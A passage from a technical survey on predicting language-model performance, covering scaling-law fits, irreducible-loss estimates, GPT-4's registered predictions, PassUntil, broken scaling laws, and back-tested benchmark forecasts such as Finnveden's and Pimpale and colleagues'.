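Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training usually adjusts a model in smaller and smaller steps, following a learning-rate schedule. The researchers matched this schedule to the length of each run, because schedules more than 25% longer than the run gave clearly worse losses.

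The researchers then used a computer to search for the five constants of the loss formula that best matched the results. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses using a measure that gives extreme misses less weight than squared error does, so that a few failed runs couldn't distort the fit. Because such a search can get stuck near its starting point, they ran it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. The last step is to enter the planned model's number of parameters and training tokens into the formula.

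Before predicting the loss of a large model, a developer can check the method by leaving the largest of the small runs out of the fit and predicting their loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this and also recommends repeating runs from different random starting values. If the prediction errors show a trend, the slope may be changing.

The fit assumes that the large model will learn from the same kind of text as the small ones, with the same design and equally good tuning. It also assumes that the formula holds outside the tested range. Even if it does, the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with scale. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted penalty is off by about 5% at 100 times the scale and about 10% at 10,000 times. Estimating the irreducible loss adds to the uncertainty, because a higher irreducible loss with a steeper slope can fit the small runs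 almost as well as a lower one with a gentler slope.

### Where two laws contradict each other

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported no sign that gains were levelling off in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but two of its laws could not both hold at every scale.

One law gives the loss of the best model for a given amount of compute, and the other gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text:

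$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Here C is in petaFLOP-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. The amount of text in an efficient run then grows only as about C^0.26, so a run with ten times the compute uses about 1.8 times the text. Substituting this into the second law gives a lower bound on the loss that falls as about C^−0.025. Under the first law, the loss falls as C^−0.050, which is twice as steep on a logarithmic chart. The loss predicted by the first law would therefore eventually drop below the lower bound, which is impossible, so at least one of the laws must fail by then.

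Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaFLOP-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Their paper gives two slightly different formulas for how the training text grows with compute, C, and switching between them moves the crossing by about that much. The laws cross at about 107,000 petaFLOP-days with the formula in the main text, 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens, and at about 11,000 with the one in an appendix, 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27.

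They also conjectured that a language model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They expected the loss to level off there or earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a follow-up from OpenAI, found the same conflict in models that generate small images. Changing the exponent for the best model size by only 5% moved the crossing a long way.

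### What the Chinchilla revision changed

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the problem to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A run stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a run planned to be that short, so these measurements made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues say that this contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than their training text. They estimated instead that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

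"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared its rule for choosing model size with Kaplan's at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule recommended 4.68 billion parameters, and the paper's own rule recommended 2.86 billion. Of two models trained at close to these sizes, the smaller did better.

Growing parameters and text equally nearly removes the contradiction. Text then grows as C^0.5, so Kaplan's lower bound falls as C^−0.0475, almost parallel to the predicted loss, and any crossing moves far beyond the original estimate. This argument is rough because Kaplan's exponents came from the runs with the unsuitable schedule. A firmer reason is that the newer formula combines parameters and text in one expression, so it can never predict a loss lower than the available text allows.

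Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. A strict test would require about a trillion tokens of the kind of web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, but their dataset had only 23 billion. Developers also had little reason to follow Kaplan's allocation after 2022.

Some indirect evidence counts against it. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, used about 9,900 petaFLOP-days, almost exactly Kaplan's estimate for the crossing. Chinchilla used about 30% less compute and beat it on a wide range of tests. The larger model therefore hadn't reached the best performance possible for a language model, although the crossing might require ten times as much compute as Kaplan estimated. The predicted loss of 1.7 remains untested, because these models learned from different text from Kaplan's.

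### Estimates of the irreducible loss

Hoffmann's value of 1.69 for E looks like confirmation of Kaplan's 1.7, but the two figures come from different text cut into tokens in different ways. Estimates of the floor also vary a great deal among fits of the same formula:

| Fit | Training text | Irreducible loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | MassiveText | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | MassiveText, 240 of the same runs | 1.82 |
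| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 1.87 |
| *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage*, parameters and tokens growing in step | C4 | 0.41 |
| *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage*, ratio varied | C4 | 1.13 |

The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is more credible than the original fit. The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. The new constants give about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two formulas predict losses that differ by only about 0.04. Their floors, E, differ by 0.13 because E is the loss of a model with infinite parameters and infinite training text, and estimating it means extrapolating far beyond any measurement.

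The two lowest values come from *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), and they differ only in which training runs the researchers included. If parameters and tokens always grow together, the fit can't separate their effects on the loss, so very different floors can match the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* used the same public collection of web pages and got 1.87. Anyone who cites a fitted floor as the limit of scaling should therefore give its uncertainty and say which runs produced it.

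Gwern's informal figure of about 0.7 for human readers is in bits per character, so it can't be compared directly with the higher estimates, which are in nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues report that their tokens average 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. If Hoffmann's tokens average between 3 and 4.3 characters, 1.69 nats per token is between 0.57 and 0.81 bits per character. The figures are roughly compatible, although people aren't ideal predictors and the texts differ.

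Converting the units doesn't make losses on different datasets comparable, because some data are harder to predict. In OpenAI's image experiments, the estimated floor on loss for the same collection of photographs rose from 602 nats per image at 8 × 8 pixels to 2,026 at 16 × 16 and 6,806 at 32 × 32. The floor rose because each image had more detail to predict, not because the models were worse.

Those experiments also provide the best evidence that such a floor exists. At 8 × 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated minimum, and the reducible loss was still following its power law. At 32 × 32 pixels, the researchers retrained the models to recognise objects. Recognition kept improving with model size even where the original loss was flattening out, so a loss near its floor doesn't show that a model has stopped gaining abilities.

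### GPT-4's registered predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss, to smaller models trained in the same way. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The report says the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute", which is ambiguous. Its abstract refers to models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to OpenAI, the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

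A second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The small models used at most 1,000 times less compute (the wording is again loose), and OpenAI says it registered the prediction before training ended. OpenAI predicted the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, which hard problems dominate, rather than the percentage of problems solved. If a model solves one problem on 90% of its attempts and another on 1%, the ordinary average is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 9.5%.

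OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it couldn't estimate very low pass rates for the small models. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and its chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

On one task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend reversed. A model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and among OpenAI's smaller models, performance did fall as size increased. GPT-4 did much better than those models, so extending their trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

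OpenAI may well have forecast the loss accurately, but outsiders can check very little of its account. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data. The charts set GPT-4's compute to 1, so nobody can place another company's model on them. The loss prediction used OpenAI's private code as its test text, and the report gives no numerical error for either prediction. OpenAI published the registered predictions only alongside the results and named no value that would have counted as failure. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* says that the method behind the predictions remains undisclosed. OpenAI's report says that the company planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs.

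### How far the curves hold

Researchers have since published more detailed tests. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied models trained on records of particle collisions. It fitted the loss formula to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then predicted the losses of five larger models, one of which used 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) uses a formula that accounts for the repetition and quality of training text. For language models with up to 7 billion parameters and mixtures of text not used to fit the formula, the average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

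Most of the loss is irreducible, so a 1% error in the total is a much larger percentage of the reducible loss. For a model like Chinchilla, the error is about 0.02, which is 8% of the reducible loss and about 15% of the improvement that the published formula predicts from 100 times the compute.

Other tests went less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted all of Hoffmann's data well, including the largest runs. But when fitted only to the runs that used less compute, the formula did poorly at predicting runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its predictions got worse as that gap grew.

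*Skaling* (2026) found something similar on another collection of runs. The formula's error was more than three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it (2.46 against 0.77). With a sparser selection of runs, the error far outside the range rose to 9.82, while a rival formula's was only 1.57. So a formula that fits the small runs well may still be the wrong one for predicting larger runs.

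Careful tuning may explain some of the difference. The particle-physics team tried several learning rates and random starting values at every size and kept the best run, which removes much of the noise. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found published scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

### PassUntil: predicting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to publicly reproduce OpenAI's HumanEval prediction. Small models fail hard problems so often that they score zero on an ordinary test. Their method, PassUntil, has the model keep answering a question until it has been right once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts then gives an estimate of the pass rate, even when it is tiny.

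They derived a law for this rate from the law for loss. A correct answer requires the right token at every step, and the probability of each token is e raised to minus its loss. Suppose that each of these losses shrinks towards zero as the same power of the parameter count N. Multiplying the probabilities then gives a pass rate P of

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha\log N$$

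The second form is a straight line, which researchers can fit to small models and extend. Hu and colleagues fitted models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted one with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data, and their best method fitted each question separately:

| Task | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
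| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The widely quoted 0.05% error is the best of these four results, which have an average error of about 6%. It must be partly luck, since a pass rate estimated from one or two successes per question is much less precise than that. A simpler method that fitted each test as a whole missed by 9% to 21%. The extrapolation was also short, to a model with 1.6 times the parameters of the largest fitted model and, with text growing in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. OpenAI claimed success across a compute gap of about 1,000 times.

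*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) suggests how far such forecasts can reach. Its back-tests used older models trained with less compute to predict an existing model trained with more. The predictions were reliable when the fitted models came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. At that distance, the relative error in the logarithm of the pass rate was about 10%. Beyond it, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This result covers one family of models on one benchmark, so OpenAI's longer-range forecast may still have been sound.

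PassUntil doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing gives even a useless model a substantial pass rate. On five of eight tasks designed to have unusual patterns, Hu and colleagues found that performance improved faster and faster compared with their straight line. They could fit these curves afterwards but didn't claim they could predict them.

### When a bend can be foreseen

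Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws smoothly, with a "break" at each join. With a single break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here y is the error or loss, x is the scale, and d is the position of the break. The slope of the curve depends on c₀ well below d and on c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f determines how gradually the slope changes.

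A gradual break affects the curve before models reach the scale where it occurs. Suppose c₁ is 0.2 and the largest model so far is at a tenth of that scale. If f is 1, the part of y above the floor a is already about 2% lower than the old power law predicts, which careful measurements could detect. If f is 0.1, the difference is about two parts in a trillion, too small for any experiment to detect. A sharp break therefore cannot be detected until somebody trains models near or beyond it.

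Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with a model learning to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 on their scale, and the formula extrapolated correctly only when fitted to measurements up to at least 720. When the earlier points contain enough information, the formula can extrapolate much better than a simple power law. In one test on translation models its error was a tenth as large (0.017 against 0.171), though the gain was much smaller on some language tasks.

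This flexibility makes the formula harder to falsify. Each additional break adds three constants, so someone who can add a break whenever a result doesn't fit can match almost anything. A commitment based on a broken scaling law should fix the number of breaks in advance and give a range for the result. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) provides such a range by using a trained network to produce a distribution of possible continuations instead of a single curve.

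The published evidence of a bend in ordinary language-model training is modest. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature, so separate lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs give different projections. This is a reason to distrust long extrapolations from very small models, but it doesn't show that the loss is about to level off.

### Reinforcement learning

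After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a program rewards successful answers. Researchers usually track the pass rate at this stage, and since no pass rate can exceed 100%, a curve with a ceiling is a natural choice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

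R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They preferred this curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law. They left roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time out of the fit, so anyone predicting with this method should specify beforehand where the fit starts.

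The S-shaped formula has a built-in ceiling, so a good fit is weak evidence that gains will end. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the formula with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fit the observed results well. In one check, the researchers fitted both to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, with the same result.

For a model trained on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on a set of mathematics problems was 100%, and the midpoint was about 4,200 processor-hours. On a programming test the ceiling was also 100%, but the midpoint was over a million processor-hours. A ceiling of 100% is just the maximum score on the test, so these fits don't predict where reinforcement learning will stop helping. The straight line must eventually fail too, because it passes 100%. To test the fitted curve against the straight line, a forecaster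 would have to choose an amount of compute at which they differ by more than the noise in the test, and publish both predictions before anyone trains a model with that much compute.

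## Benchmark scores predicted from smaller or earlier models

A forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict how it will do on tests that people care about. Forecasters usually predict a benchmark score by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models and extending it. The horizontal axis can be training compute, loss or release date. Several forecasters have published such predictions since 2020, and developers have released enough new models to check them.

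### The S-shaped curve

A benchmark score has a floor, which is about 25% for a model that guesses on four-option questions, and a ceiling of 100%. Between them, the score often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that researchers fit to reinforcement learning has this shape. It starts at the score from guessing and rises fastest halfway between the floor and the ceiling. Forecasters often rescale scores so that guessing counts as 0% and the maximum as 100%. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% then becomes 20%, because the model has gained 15 of the 75 points available above chance.

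The rescaled score grows exponentially along the horizontal axis far below the midpoint, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially far above it. If the axis shows the logarithm of compute, the error near the ceiling follows a power law in compute, much as the reducible loss does.

The upper half is hard to fit because early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. Here are two hypothetical curves with the same steepness, one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 60%:

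| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 55.5% |

With 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 11% by about 1.4 points, so the first three models' scores are not enough to tell the curves apart. With ten times more compute, the curves differ by 12.5 points.

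Most forecasters avoid the problem by assuming a ceiling, usually 100%, which leaves only the curve's steepness and midpoint to estimate. But this also makes the curve symmetrical, so the speed of the early gains determines the speed of the late ones, which may not be true of actual models.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) applied this method to GPT-3 and seven smaller models that OpenAI had tested on the same benchmarks. Finnveden plotted scores against loss because plotting them against parameter count would have understated the benefit of size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the smaller ones. Finnveden then used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the parameters, text and compute each loss would require.

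He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. Without equal weighting, the sudden improvement in arithmetic would have made the overall trend seem to accelerate, because arithmetic had ten benchmarks and the average category had about 4.5. He also had to choose a maximum for each category. He set it about 5% above the human score where one existed, and guessed it for translation.

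Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. He expected the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too soon, and thought the sigmoids were more likely to underestimate scores than to overestimate them. He drew no straight line for arithmetic, unscrambling words, or ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool earlier models. He fitted no sigmoid to ANLI either, because GPT-3's scores on it had barely begun to improve.

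He concluded that near-maximum scores needed at least 1,000 times more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more were enough, and thought 10,000 times might be. He thought success more likely than not with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. At his rate of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger sums buy 2.4 × 10²⁸ to 2.4 × 10²⁹. In his scaling law, parameters grow as compute to the power 1/1.74. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion, that gives about 35 trillion parameters for 10,000 times the compute, and 130 to 490 trillion for 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

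These figures depend heavily on where the curves approach their ceilings. In Finnveden's formulas, the required parameters scale as L^−13.2 and the required text as L^−9.71, where L is the loss, so the compute scales as about L^−22.9. A model that needs a loss 5% lower than the fitted curve suggests would need 3.2 times as much compute, and one that needs a loss 10% lower would need 11 times as much.

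The forecast is incomplete as a commitment because it has no deadline and "somewhat surprised" isn't a probability. But the fitted curves give an expected score for any later model, and Finnveden later checked the forecast.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM, released in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which comes to about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden added its scores to his old chart without refitting the curves. The average landed on the trend. The categories didn't all do so:

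| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | Common-sense reasoning, reading, overall average | Completing passages, resolving pronouns, answering factual questions |
| GPT-4 (2023) | ARC, school science questions | HellaSwag, everyday events; overall average | WinoGrande, pronouns; DROP, reading with arithmetic |

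Finnveden was cautious about the match for PaLM. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so he had to infer PaLM's position on the horizontal axis from its size and training text. The weighting of the categories was also arbitrary. Finally, developers had had two years since GPT-3 to improve their methods, which should have put PaLM above a trend based only on scale, but he thought it was, if anything, slightly below.

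By then Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text was inefficient, so the compute figures on Finnveden's chart were out of date. One commenter overlaid the published charts and estimated that performance that had seemed to need 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 10²⁵. Finnveden disagreed with the calculation because his extrapolation had already assumed that text would grow faster than Kaplan's short-term rule implied, and because the two groups' losses came from different text and different tokens and so weren't directly comparable.

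In 2023 he redrew the chart with reducible loss on the horizontal axis, estimated from the Chinchilla formula. For the GPT-3 models, he converted the reported losses into parameters and tokens under Kaplan's law and put those into the Chinchilla formula. A simpler conversion gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.6 in compute for GPT-3 and about 4 for the smallest models. Changing the axis raised the predicted rate of progress per unit of compute before he had added any new scores. Anyone who had written the 2020 forecast as "this score at this many FLOP" would have had to either keep a compute estimate they no longer believed or change the prediction.

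Finnveden next compared the trend with PaLM-2's results. Google hadn't disclosed the model's size, so he used figures from a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. He thought the equivalent training compute for a well-proportioned model could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fitted average was slightly below PaLM-2's results at the low figure and slightly above them at the high one, so the model appeared to be on trend. The same categories as before were above and below the trend.

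OpenAI had published GPT-4 results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and outsiders estimated its compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The average was again on the curve, or a little below it if GPT-4's better training methods should have raised its scores.

The averages therefore held over a roughly 60-fold increase in compute, well short of the 1,000-fold increase that Finnveden had named as the minimum for near-maximum scores. In his 2023 comments, he estimated from the redrawn chart that reaching 90% of the maximum would take about ten times more compute, and reaching 95% about a thousand times more. Another commenter objected that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended the broken power laws described earlier. Finnveden thought it plausible that how fast models rise above chance level is a poor guide to how fast they approach the maximum, but his data points were too noisy to fit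 the top of the curve separately.

### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023), by David Owen, tested the same idea on more models, using results for 36 model sizes from 11 families that covered five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen calculated a loss for each model from its parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with an optimal split between parameters and tokens. He set aside the larger models' results, fitted sigmoids to the rest and measured how far the predictions were from the actual scores.

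Predictions of the average score over a whole benchmark suite missed by 6 percentage points on average when they extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. The error grew as the gap in compute widened. The method also needed scores above chance level, because scores near chance gave little warning of a steep rise.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. Owen predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, which was much better than chance or a simple average, but the error was far larger for a minority. Multiple-choice tasks were especially hard to predict.

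Averaging across tasks helps because overestimates and underestimates cancel. If predictions for 25 tasks are each off by 15 points and the misses are independent, the prediction for their average is typically off by only 3. Misses with a cause that affects all the tasks, such as a better training method, don't cancel. In a separate collection of 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the logarithm of the average error also fell almost linearly as loss fell.

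Owen used the fit to forecast that, if trends continued, scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, would exceed the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast is hard to check because scaled compute depends on a model's parameter and training token counts, which leading companies have mostly stopped publishing.

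### Predicting scores from other scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) worked around the missing figures by using models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as the measure of scale. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination, PC-1, explained around 80% of the variance, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). Ruan and colleagues treated the leading combinations as measures of general ability and fitted sigmoid curves to predict scores on harder tests from them.

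Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the method correctly predicted GPT-4's results on agent tests, in which language models carry out tasks in several steps. For tasks on which abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly, it predicted the rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

Pimpale and colleagues point out that researchers must run a model from a new family on several benchmarks before they can place it on the curve. The method can therefore predict the model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones, but only after the model is built. To predict next year's scores, a forecaster must also predict the general ability of next year's models.

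### Six methods and a forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues added that step. They used six methods, which combine two inputs, training compute and release date, with three ways of predicting a benchmark score. The first fits a sigmoid directly from the input to the score. The other two fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the score. One uses PC-1 as the measure, and the other uses the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

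They tested these on 38 models and six benchmarks. After dividing the models by release date into four groups, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only frontier models counted in the error, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in which 0.10 is 10 percentage points:

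| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on both indirect routes, since it is a proxy for both growth in compute and improvements in methods. The team used the second-best method, from release date through Elo, for its forecasts because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the other scores.

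They forecast agents' scores on three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real faults in Python software. Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that human experts get 1. An agent's score depends greatly on its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple tools (two command shells and a file editor) and 62.2% with the best public ones. The team therefore made a low forecast for agents with simple tools and a high one for the best agents.

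For January 2026, the paper gives predictions of 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but its list of contributions gives them as 55% and 85%. The discrepancy is small, but a formal commitment would need one number for each prediction. For the same date, the paper gives predictions of 55% and 66% on Cybench. It gives only one figure for RE-Bench, 0.73, based on data that others gathered with little effort to get the best out of the models.

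### How the forecast did

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from the AI Digest's survey of 421 people around the start of that year.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
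| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The extrapolation was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. It was closer than a forecast of no change on all three, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where that forecast would have missed by 9 points. It was slightly closer than the survey median on the first two benchmarks and much further off on RE-Bench. These are all best scores, so they can't be used to test the low forecasts of 54% and 55%, which were for simple tools.

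The misses look different when converted into time. At the end of 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified were about three months behind the forecast, while Cybench was about six months ahead and RE-Bench was well over a year ahead. These conversions use a second set of estimates from Pimpale and colleagues, who expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, and 90% on Cybench and a score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026. Combining these dates with the January forecasts gives the rough speed at which each fitted curve was rising.

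The RE-Bench comparison is the weakest. The score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. The forecast also assumed a ceiling of 1.67, which the team took to be the best achievable average, but the maxima Epoch lists for the seven tasks average 1.82.

The team had warned that its forecasts might be too low. It had fitted them almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models such as o1, so they didn't account for the extra compute that newer models use while answering. It had also noticed that the low and high forecasts for Cybench were close together, probably because few people had yet tried hard to improve agents on that test. Either factor could explain the large miss on Cybench.

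Neither explains SWE-benchVerified, where other forecasters were also too optimistic. The scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Respondents to the survey had expected developers to train specifically for the test. Defects in the benchmark's problems may have held scores down, but Epoch AI doubted that they capped scores at 80%, because the many models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems.

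The only stated uncertainty was in the dates. The 95% range for the date of an RE-Bench score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside it, but a range nearly eight years wide is likely to contain the result. On the interval score described earlier, where lower is better, the range gets 7.75, its width in years. A two-year range that missed by one month would have scored 5.3.

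### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Most of the successful predictions above were of average scores across tasks, while critics of benchmark extrapolation concentrate on single tasks. Lourie and colleagues, who found a close fit to a simple linear trend in 39% of cases, as noted earlier, also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61% may still be predictable because they follow a sigmoid instead of a straight line, but tasks on which scores jump around or fall as models grow are not.

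Some trends reverse, as one did with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Researchers tested versions of PaLM on eleven tasks from the same contest on which larger models had done worse. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as the contest's models. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It improved throughout on one task and kept falling on four. Extending the contest's downward trends would therefore have given the wrong prediction on seven of the eleven tasks. Fitting a sigmoid can't predict these reversals, because a sigmoid either only rises or only falls.

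Wu and Lo found related patterns inside single benchmarks when they grouped the questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance followed a U shape. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and then rose steadily. At first the two groups offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began its steady rise. A forecaster could have found some sign of this in the separate curves, but none in the overall score.

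The LessWrong post "Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?" made a more general case. It compared each task's improvement from one increase in model size with its improvement from the next, and found almost no correlation. This is a severe test because both gains depend on the middle model's score. If luck makes that score too high, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. If every task truly improved by the same amount at each step, and all the scores had independent errors of equal size, the two measured gains would have a correlation of −0.5. A correlation near zero might therefore mean that tasks really did differ in how fast they improve, but the measurements were noisy.

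Epoch AI similarly replies that earlier analyses used only a few models and found performance unpredictable, while Owen's longer series showed significant though imperfect predictability. This counters the claim that single tasks are impossible to predict, but a forecaster who picks one task still risks choosing one of the minority with very large errors.

### Model ladders

Some of the irregularity comes from marking answers as either right or wrong. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the correct option a probability of 10% and one wrong option 60%. A larger model gives the same two options 30% and 45%. Both models choose the wrong option and score zero, but the loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.20.

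To forecast a large model's benchmark score with a model ladder, researchers train a series of small models. They fit one curve that predicts the loss on a task's correct answers from parameter count and training tokens, then a sigmoid that predicts accuracy from that loss. Meta used a similar two-step method to forecast multiple-choice scores for Llama 3. In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from a ladder that used about 1% of the larger models' training compute. Their predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks. On four others they missed by about 7 points on average, and these were often the tasks whose scores fluctuated most during training.

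So a developer who controls the training data and chooses tasks with stable scores can predict results on single tasks from experiments that use very little compute. An outsider has neither advantage. The second step can also fail, because accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too. A model may give the correct answer more probability and still get the question wrong if the probability of one wrong answer rises even more.

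### Back-tests and preregistered forecasts

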